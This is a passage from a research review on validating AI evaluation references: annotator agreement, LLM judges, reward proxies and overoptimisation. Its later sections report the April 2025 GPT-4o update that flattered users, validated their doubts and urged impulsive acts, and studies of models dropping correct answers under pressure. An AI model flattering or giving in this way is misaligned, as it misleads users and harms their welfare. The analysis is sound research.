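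The researchers also labelled 60 of the messages themselves. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between the crowd's majority labels and the researchers' labels was 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. With only 60 messages, changing one label moves kappa by roughly 0.03.

Individual annotators had similar raw agreement on leaks (78.4%) and omissions (75.8%), but their agreement corrected for chance was 0.56 on leaks and only 0.12 on omissions. They marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something, and two people marking messages at random at that rate would agree 72.4% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²). The annotators also had little information for judging omissions, because they saw two draft messages but not the emails and files that the agent had read.

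Four LLM judges also disagreed with each other until Tamber and colleagues showed them human annotations of other messages written for the same task.

| Average kappa | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Between judges, without annotations | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Between judges, with annotations | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Judges and researchers, without annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Judges and researchers, with annotations of the other message | 0.54 | 0.37 |

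When judging leaks, the judges' agreement with each other rose much more than their agreement with the researchers, though the two were measured on different messages. Some of the new agreement may reflect the crowd's view, which all the judges had by then read. The researchers' labels are also the view of a small group, and Tamber and colleagues accept that people may legitimately hold different privacy norms.

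### One proxy and two results

Jha did not train a reward model, but conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between groups because they learn from individual labels rather than averages. The label figures show how large the effect could be at the start. A proxy that perfectly reproduced the crowd's labels on the 2,885 unanimous items would match the experts on only 76.4% of them.

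Optimisation could widen the gap. Suppose crowdworkers prefer answers of about 600 words and experts prefer about 300. Each group deducts half a point times the square of an answer's distance from its ideal length, measured in hundreds of words. A policy starts at 200 words, and a developer trains it against a perfect copy of the crowd's scores.

| Average length | Proxy and crowd score | Expert score |
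|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 300 words | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 400 words | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 500 words | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 600 words | 10.0 | 5.5 |

The proxy is faultless if the crowd is the reference, but if the experts are the reference, the same run is clearly overoptimised from 300 words onwards. If the developer had copied the experts' scores instead, training would have stopped at 300 words and both groups would have recorded an improvement.

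Real reward models may also strongly prefer one answer when annotators are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on MultiPref favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. Training a policy against such a model does little to steer it towards answers that both sides would accept.

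Two experiments come close to testing the conjecture. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on the crowd's preferences and leak labels but left out the omission labels, which were too sparse. A small Nemotron policy trained against it leaked in 27.8% of cases instead of 56.1%, but its omissions rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the reference measures only leaks or only omissions.

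*EditScore* (2025) used two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, instead of human groups to label the same image edits. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and a policy against each reward model, then had both labellers score both policies. GPT-4.1 gave the policy trained on its own labels 6.38 and the other 6.29, while GPT-5 gave the same two policies 5.83 and 5.77 respectively. Changing the reference changed the scores but not the ranking. Two models from one company may agree more than experts and crowdworkers do, so this result is weak evidence about human groups.

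## Validating a judge when raters reasonably disagree

Experts and crowdworkers may disagree because they have different standards, but a single person can also find two ratings of the same answer equally defensible. Developers usually check an LLM judge by combining several people's ratings of each item into one label and counting how often the judge matches it. When an item has more than one reasonable rating, this check can select the wrong judge or make a judge look better than the people it is meant to replace.

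### One answer or every reasonable answer

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) wrote *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, which they later extended and retitled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The paper compares two ways of asking for a rating. In the first, *forced choice*, a rater picks one option, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". In the second, the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply, and the marked options form a *response set*. With two options, the possible response sets are only "toxic", only "not toxic", and both.

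For example, the comment "typical lawyer" could be a joke between colleagues or an insult. A rater who doesn't know the context might accept both ratings, but forced choice records only the one the rater happens to pick.

The paper's model describes how the recorded ratings arise:

O = F × E × θ*

- θ* gives the share of raters who would choose each response set if they rated carefully.
- E describes rater error, which turns these sets into the ones that raters actually report.
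- F describes how raters pick a single option from their set.
- O gives the share of raters who choose each option under forced choice, which is usually all that a developer sees.

Suppose two populations rate the same comment without making errors. Raters who accept both options answer "toxic" one time in three.

| Population | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Answer "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" |
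|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

In population B, 40% answer "toxic" when forced to choose, made up of the 20% who accept only "toxic" and a third of the 60% who accept both answers. The yes-or-no ratings are identical in A and B, but people in A firmly disagree with each other, while most people in B accept both answers. Collecting more yes-or-no ratings would not reveal this difference. Errors can also produce the same numbers. If half the raters accept only "toxic", half accept only "not toxic", and a fifth of the first half misread the comment and answer "not toxic", 40% answer "toxic".

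Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced-choice ratings determine the response sets only if every possible set has its own option. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a third option, "maybe", and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The model also assumes that all raters of an item make errors at the same rates and choose between acceptable options in the same way.

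A divergence test with a yes-or-no reference can miss a change for the same reason. If raters respond to a policy's early outputs as population A does and to its later outputs as population B does, the reference records 40% toxic both times, even though the share of people who would accept a "toxic" rating has doubled.

### Measuring the judge's decisions

A judge's ratings usually lead to a decision. For example, a platform might hide a comment if at least half of the raters accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating, though the threshold is a policy choice. *Decision consistency* is the share of items on which the judge's ratings lead to the same decision as the humans' ratings. *Prevalence bias* is the share of items that meet the threshold for toxic under the judge's ratings minus the share that meet it under the humans' ratings. A developer can estimate how often the judge accepts "toxic"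 for each item by asking it about the item several times.

The next example has four comments and two judges. Each cell gives the percentage of "toxic" answers under forced choice, followed by the percentage of response sets that include "toxic".

| Comment | Humans | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 37 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 30 |
| 2 | 30 / 51 | 30 / 30 | 10 / 60 |
| 3 | 40 / 58 | 40 / 40 | 20 / 60 |
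| 4 | 70 / 79 | 70 / 70 | 40 / 80 |

Judge X reproduces the humans' forced choices exactly, so its majority answer matches theirs on all four comments, whereas Judge Y's matches on three. However, applying a 50% threshold to the humans' response sets would hide comments 2, 3 and 4. Judge X would hide only comment 4, so its decision consistency is 50% and its prevalence bias is −50 percentage points. Judge Y would hide the same three comments as the humans.

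Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the response sets directly, using the average squared difference between the humans' and the judge's acceptance rates. For the rating "toxic" in this example, that difference is 0.039 for Judge X and 0.003 for Judge Y, so an evaluator can select the better judge without knowing the threshold. Prevalence bias alone would be a poor guide because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

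### How much worse the selected judge can be

The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. According to Guerdan and colleagues, standard validation with forced-choice ratings selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The maximum gap was 34% in the first version, which tested five models on toxicity alone.

The human response sets in these experiments are simulated, because the datasets contain only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues used a number β for the chance that a rater who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. If a share p of raters answers "toxic", the share who accept that rating is

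p + β(1 − p).

In population B, two-thirds of the raters who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", so the formula gives 0.4 + 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.8. The human figures in the table of four comments use β = 0.3.

The researchers could measure β for the judges by asking them in both formats. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, and they then tried values in the same range for humans. The results therefore show how far a developer could go wrong if people resolve doubts as differently as these models do, but not how far developers typically do. For the toxicity task, they also deliberately sampled comments on which the original raters disagreed.

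The tables in the appendix also assign some raters who answered "not toxic" to the set containing only "toxic", although the model requires each rater's answer to come from their own set. This doesn't affect the decision measures, which depend only on how many people accept "toxic", but it can affect the squared difference, which also uses the acceptance rate for "not toxic".

On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread of forced-choice ratings was closest to the humans'. Choosing it over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. β was zero for humans on this task, so their forced-choice and response-set ratings were identical. The mismatch came from the judges, which the developer would have validated on single answers and then used to give response sets. Using the same format for both would avoid this particular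 mistake. The usual method did select the best judge on one of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another.

When people have already given forced-choice ratings, a developer can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use it to estimate β. This worked almost as well as knowing β exactly. The paper's main text gives the sample size as 100 paired ratings, but its appendix gives 200. If the developer can't collect such a sample, Guerdan and colleagues suggest using KL divergence to compare the distributions of ratings, instead of comparing majority answers. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and the main text and an appendix caption favour opposite orders.

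### Why a pooled label flatters the judge

Response sets help a developer choose between judges. When developers instead test whether a judge can replace a human rater, they often make an unfair comparison. They compare the judge with a *pooled label*, such as the median of all the human ratings, but compare the humans with one another. Pooling removes much of the random variation in individual ratings, so a pooled label is easier to agree with than one person's ratings.

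The size of this advantage is simple to calculate if each rating is the item's quality plus independent noise. Suppose the ratings of any two people have a correlation of 0.5. One person's correlation with the average of k other people is then

0.5 × √k / √(1 + 0.5(k − 1)).

If human raters score 0.5 against each other, one rater would score 0.65 against the pooled label of six others. A judge that behaved exactly like one more human rater would also score 0.65 against the pooled label, so comparing its score with the humans' 0.5 would make it look better than a human when it is only as good.

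*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three sets of ratings from software engineering. Three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of code on content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. Six people rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to their code) explained what had changed and why. Nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

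| Criterion | Mostly or fully agreed | Partly agreed | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, content adequacy (Java / Python) | 51% / 32% | 45% / 56% | 4% / 12% |
| Summaries, conciseness (Java / Python) | 64% / 43% | 33% / 51% | 3% / 6% |
| Summaries, fluency (Java / Python) | 48% / 30% | 47% / 60% | 5% / 10% |
| Commit messages, what changed | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 21% | 29% | 50% |
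| Readability | 48% | 45% | 7% |

The groups depend on the number of raters, so the rows are not strictly comparable. A summary is contested if all three ratings differ, and a commit message if the highest and lowest ratings are at least two points apart. The first column covers summaries and commit messages whose raters all agreed, but for readability it covers items where at least five of the nine students gave the median rating. For every criterion, raters fully or mostly agreed on fewer than two-thirds of the items.

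For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues use a *matched human baseline*. They hold out each rater in turn and compare that person's ratings with the median of the others'. This means the judge and the held-out rater are both compared with a pooled label, although the label used for the judge includes one more rater. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, given here with a maximum of 1 instead of 100.

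On readability, the best judge from the original study, Mistral Large, scored 0.28 against the pooled label. It appeared to beat the students, who scored 0.23 against each other, but it fell below the matched baseline of 0.40. With only 124 items, that shortfall was not statistically significant.

The matched baseline also changed the results substantially for contested commit messages. On how well the messages explained why the code had changed, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, compared with 0.40 between humans. Against the matched baseline of 0.57, GPT-4's lead fell from 0.23 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

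### When a human shows the same lead

Matching the label does not remove a second source of bias. Researchers identify contested items by their differing ratings, then use the same ratings to measure human agreement, which lowers the measured agreement. The judge's ratings play no part in the selection, so its agreement isn't lowered in the same way.

Suppose every item deserves a 3, and each rater independently gives it a 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. A researcher selects the items on which three raters gave three different ratings. On these items, each rater is on average 1.0 points from the midpoint of the other two. A fourth person who rates in the same way, but whose ratings weren't used to select the items, is on average 0.78 points from the same midpoints. The selection alone makes the fourth person appear to understand contested items better.

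He and colleagues use two controls for this. The *split-panel control* divides six raters into two groups of three. One group's ratings determine which items are contested, and the other group's ratings provide both the human baseline and the label for the judge. They average the results over all 20 ways of choosing the selecting group. With this control, GPT-4's lead on contested explanations of why the code had changed fell to 0.03.

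The other control puts a human in the judge's place. The researchers hold out each rater in turn, identify contested items from the remaining ratings, and score the held-out rater as they would a model. If the held-out rater also appears to beat the panel, selecting the contested items can produce such a lead by itself.

GPT-4-turbo had a large lead on the content adequacy of contested summaries, and it remained after matching. The control reproduced it with a human:

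| Lead over the human baseline | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, matched baseline | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Human in the judge's place | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo on the same items as the human | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The last two rows cover more summaries than the first, because a summary now counts as contested when the two remaining raters disagree. On those summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller than the human's. The original lead therefore isn't evidence that the model judges disputed summaries better than people do. The published data list three ratings per summary without identifying the raters, so the "human" in this test is not one consistent person.

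A third comparison treats the judge as one more rater and measures its agreement with each individual. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 on the contested explanations. This comparison avoids pooling the human ratings, but the researchers still select items by how much the humans disagree. When only the other five raters identified the contested messages and supplied the label, the held-out human led GPT-4 by 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.12.

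### Results for three newer models

The original judges were mostly older models, so He and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table gives each judge's agreement with the pooled label over all items.

| Criterion | Human baseline | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
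| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| What changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

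All three models were significantly below the human baseline on every criterion. Opus 4.8 did better than the original judge on four of the nine criteria, and the other two models did better on two each. On contested explanations of why the code had changed, the newer models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, which is above the 0.40 between humans but below the matched baseline of 0.57.

These results don't necessarily mean that newer models understand code less well. He et al. reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and the original judges were the best of several candidates under those prompts. Krippendorff's alpha also counts consistently stricter scoring as disagreement. A model that ranked the summaries exactly as the humans did but scored each one a point lower would get a low alpha, although it could still pick the best of several answers.

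Like kappa on the privacy labels, alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly every item gets the same rating. Opus 4.8 scored −0.03 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.04 on the messages where all six people agreed on how to rate the explanation of why the code had changed. He et al. attribute these low scores to the skewed distribution of ratings.

The researchers also tested two methods that combine several verdicts from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. One, CodeVisionary, scored 0.52 on readability, above the human baseline of 0.40. This lead became significant in a stricter check that scored the judge and the held-out student against the same eight people. This is the clearest case of a judge matching the panel more closely than an individual did, but CodeVisionary scored well below the baseline on most other criteria.

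To rank many judges, He and colleagues propose a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement*. It is 0 for random ratings and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual humans as they are to each other. Each item's weight is the average distance between random ratings and the human ratings, minus the average distance between the human ratings themselves, or zero if the result is negative. On a five-point scale with all ratings equally common, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, while one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero.

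The weighting reduces noise, but it can remove items on which raters disagree for principled reasons. If three raters give an answer 1 and three give it 5, the average distance between raters is 2.4, compared with 2.0 for random ratings. The item therefore has no effect on the score, even though the raters may hold clear and opposite views. He et al. recommend reporting separate results for each level of agreement alongside the score, and leaving contested items to human reviewers.

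### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. Like the matched baseline, it holds out each annotator in turn, but it then compares both the judge and the held-out annotator with the same remaining annotators.

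For each item, the test records which of the two is closer to the others. With categories, closeness is the share of the others who chose the same category. With numerical ratings, it is based on the squared distance from theirs. The judge beats an annotator if

share of items where the annotator is closer − share where the judge is closer < ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

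A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge is closer on 20, the annotator is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. The difference in rates is 0.05, which is significantly below an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.014). If the result is the same for all three annotators, the judge passes even after the correction.

In experiments with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompting. The result often depended on the criterion. For skin lesions, every model tested passed on criteria involving colour but had difficulty with shape.

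Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the test is less likely to approve a judge when annotators disagree strongly, whether the cause is untrained or unsuitable annotators, unclear guidelines, or a subjective question. When the remaining annotators are inconsistent, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the excluded annotator agrees with them better. The researchers consider this partly useful, since a failed test may alert a developer to a problem with the annotation.

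Poor annotators can also help a judge pass. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, and so does the judge. The judge and the held-out person are each closer to the other two people's answers on 12.5% of items and tie on the rest, so the expected difference is zero. With 100 items and ε = 0.2, the judge will almost always pass. With 50 items and ε = 0.1, it will usually fail. In both cases, replacing the annotators loses nothing because their labels are random.

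One of the ten datasets shows a milder version of this. Crowdworkers sorted word associations into 16 types of relationship, and pairs of them chose the same type only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 38% of the items but passed because it beat half of the eight crowdworkers. In repeated tests with three crowdworkers and 100 items, it beat an average of only 17% of the crowdworkers.

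The test also favours majority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority label does at least as well as every annotator on every item. If 60% of annotators hold one principled view and 40% hold another, this judge would get a perfect result by ignoring the minority every time. The paper's appendix offers a version of the test for subjective tasks that accounts for minority opinions.

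### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | Assumption about disagreement | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Response sets | One person may accept several ratings, and everyone chooses between them in the same way when forced | All reasonable ratings of each item, or a small sample with both kinds of rating |
| Matched baseline and controls | The panel's median is a fair target for comparing a judge with a person | Individual ratings from at least four people per item, or six for the split-panel control |
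| Alternative annotator test | The other annotators' collective view is the best available substitute for the truth | At least three people and 50 to 100 items |

The alternative annotator test needs the fewest ratings. If three people each rate the same 100 items, it needs 300, while the split-panel control would need 600 for those items. If an earlier study has published each person's ratings, either method may need almost no new ones, but many datasets contain only pooled labels.

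Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question takes little extra effort. Collecting response sets takes more, and becomes difficult with longer scales because five options allow 31 different sets. Guerdan and colleagues had only eight ratings per summary, so they reduced the five-point scale to two categories.

A developer could ask six people to give both a single rating and a response set for each of the same 100 items. These 1,200 answers would be enough to run all three methods, but might cover too few contested items to learn much about them. If only 4% of the items were contested, as with the content adequacy of the Java summaries, there would be four.

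## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update within days because the model was too *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The reference was in dispute, as OpenAI's checks had given conflicting results before the launch. The main evidence is OpenAI's own account in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

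### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

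### What changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The two posts differ slightly on the ratings, with the first describing them as a normal part of training and the second presenting the signal as an addition.

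Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such tests can miss a problem that appears only when changes are combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 1.8 points with one change and by 0.6 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

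### Conflicting verdicts before launch

| Evidence | What it covered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some felt it was slightly off |
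| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No result given |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process | None |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because of the positive signals from users in the trial. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

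The trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied on thumbs ratings, so the proxy and the reference were partly the same measure. If users rate flattering answers more highly, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and a trial that counts the same ratings shows an improvement.

The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI should have trusted its expert testers. They had not identified the problem either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that false-alarm rate, we can learn little from one correct warning about how reliable their impressions are.

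After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. According to OpenAI figures reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of the chat interfaces, also found that ChatGPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

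This episode is not a divergence test, because OpenAI changed several things at once and released a single version, not a series of models trained with increasing weight on user ratings. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a small weight on the new signal would have helped, or at what weight it began to do harm. Neither post gives the weights of the signals, the size of the trial or any test scores. OpenAI also had an interest in describing the failure as one that better procedures would fix.

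### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests, as The Decoder recounts. In its January 2026 retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before the protests, which concerned other versions of GPT-4o that also flattered users to some extent.

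OpenAI justified this by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates demand, because most of them could not choose the model. If 5% of users had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

The users' best argument is that they knew what they were choosing. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some users had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and building their work around it, and objected to losing it without warning. Others wanted to choose whom they talked to. Only 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment such as companionship. This counts against the suggestion in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the campaign can be understood as grief over a lost attachment rather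 than a rational assessment of what users had lost. However, the campaigners are not a representative sample of users.

The campaign was also still going in October 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described a proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). People who want GPT-4o could then run it themselves, and OpenAI would not have to maintain it or offer it to anyone else.

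The best argument on the other side is that a user's approval leaves out much of the harm. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may be delighted to hear they were right, but the other person in the quarrel doesn't rate the answer. Serious harm may also be too rare for a small trial to detect. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of including none of them. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms, but these users are among those a flattering model might harm most.

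### Short-term approval, considered approval and welfare

The two sides are partly using different references. A thumbs-up given right after an answer records *short-term approval*. *Considered approval* is what the user would say later, after trying other models and learning that this one flatters. *Welfare* is how well the user's life goes, including effects the user never traces to the model. A man who shows ChatGPT a weak business plan may enjoy the praise and still defend it a month later, but lose his savings on the plan within the year.

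The campaign for GPT-4o is evidence of the campaigners' considered approval, since they kept asking for the model after months with its successors, but it is not evidence about their welfare. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is closer to considered approval than short-term feedback is, but using it as the reference still relies on users to notice the harm.

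### Flattery and willingness to make amends

Several experiments have measured users' ratings of flattering models alongside another outcome, but none tested the April update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a reply that took their side or one that blamed them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering replies, in points on seven-point scales.

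| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change. They did not seem to recognise the flattery, and often described the flattering model as objective or fair. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the reply changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

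Two features of the design make the harm harder to judge. First, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that they told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the difference may come from that model persuading people to apologise. Second, less willingness to apologise is a bad outcome only if the person was at fault. Reddit users had voted that the person was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but that vote is another reference someone could dispute, and in the real conflicts nobody heard the other side.

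### Three weeks of flattering advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering version of GPT-4o with neutral and challenging versions, and with no AI. They assigned each of 1,364 people to one of these four conditions. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

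People found the flattering version more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one. Those who used it were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This difference is small. If satisfaction is normally distributed in both groups, a random person from the neutral group would be the more satisfied of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The measure was also exploratory, although the researchers had preregistered it. They found no difference in emotional well-being, time spent with other people or intellectual humility. The results therefore support a modest negative effect on social life, but not the claim that flattery makes the average user unhappy.

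The trend over time matters more for OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. People felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering version. At least over this period, longer use did not lead people to see through the flattery. A reward based on satisfaction after three weeks could also have favoured the flattering version.

Repeat visits are an equally doubtful guide, because flattery raised people's stated intention to return in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) put more weight on whether people had done what they came for than on time spent, but said the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

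In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Almost half chose one of the other styles, so even short-term approval depends on which users a company asks.

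*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labelling a flattering chatbot changed what people thought of it but not its influence on them. The 2,800 participants discussed a personal dispute with the chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that it was an AI, and others saw a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its harms. Informed users may therefore judge a model better and still be no better protected from its influence.

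### More flattery without higher ratings

The April episode did not include a sweep across levels of flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026) came closer to one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by testing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one without instructions and three instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version and rated it. In another, 198 people each used one version to improve two emails, which a language model then graded from 0 to 5 without being told which version had helped. The researchers also measured how often each version answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

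| Version | Accuracy after pressure | Respect rating, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective | Improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| No instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The ratings, on five-point scales, rise between the first two rows and then level off, while accuracy keeps falling. A developer relying on user approval would have avoided the most accurate version but could not have told the ordinary model from one that almost always gave in. The raters did not see the factual questions, so they were not knowingly choosing wrong answers.

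The emails improved by similar amounts with every version. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain could rule out differences of more than about 0.2 points from the ordinary model, but the average improvement was only 0.3 points, so a meaningful difference could remain. The instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

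### Warranted support

That distinction matters for the dispute over GPT-4o because some users asked for warmth, while the model's critics objected to flattery. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of conversations, scores the two separately, with 390 cases in which a model should resist flattering the user and 110 in which the user deserves support. The table shows the failure rates under an ordinary prompt and under one the benchmark calls "factual".

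| Model | Flattery cases failed, ordinary → factual | Support cases failed, ordinary → factual |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 7.4% | 5.5% → 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8% → 7.2% | 0.9% → 25.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% → 3.1% | 0.9% → 15.5% |

The factual prompt removed most of the flattery, but it also made the models withhold support that users deserved. A developer who measured only flattery would have recorded a clear success, but users would have had good reason to complain that the new model was cold. Under a third prompt, the models failed far fewer flattery cases than under the ordinary prompt, though more than under the factual one. GPT-6-Astra came closest to its result under the factual prompt, failing 8.2% of the flattery cases, and it failed none of the support cases.

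## Testing a proxy against several rival references

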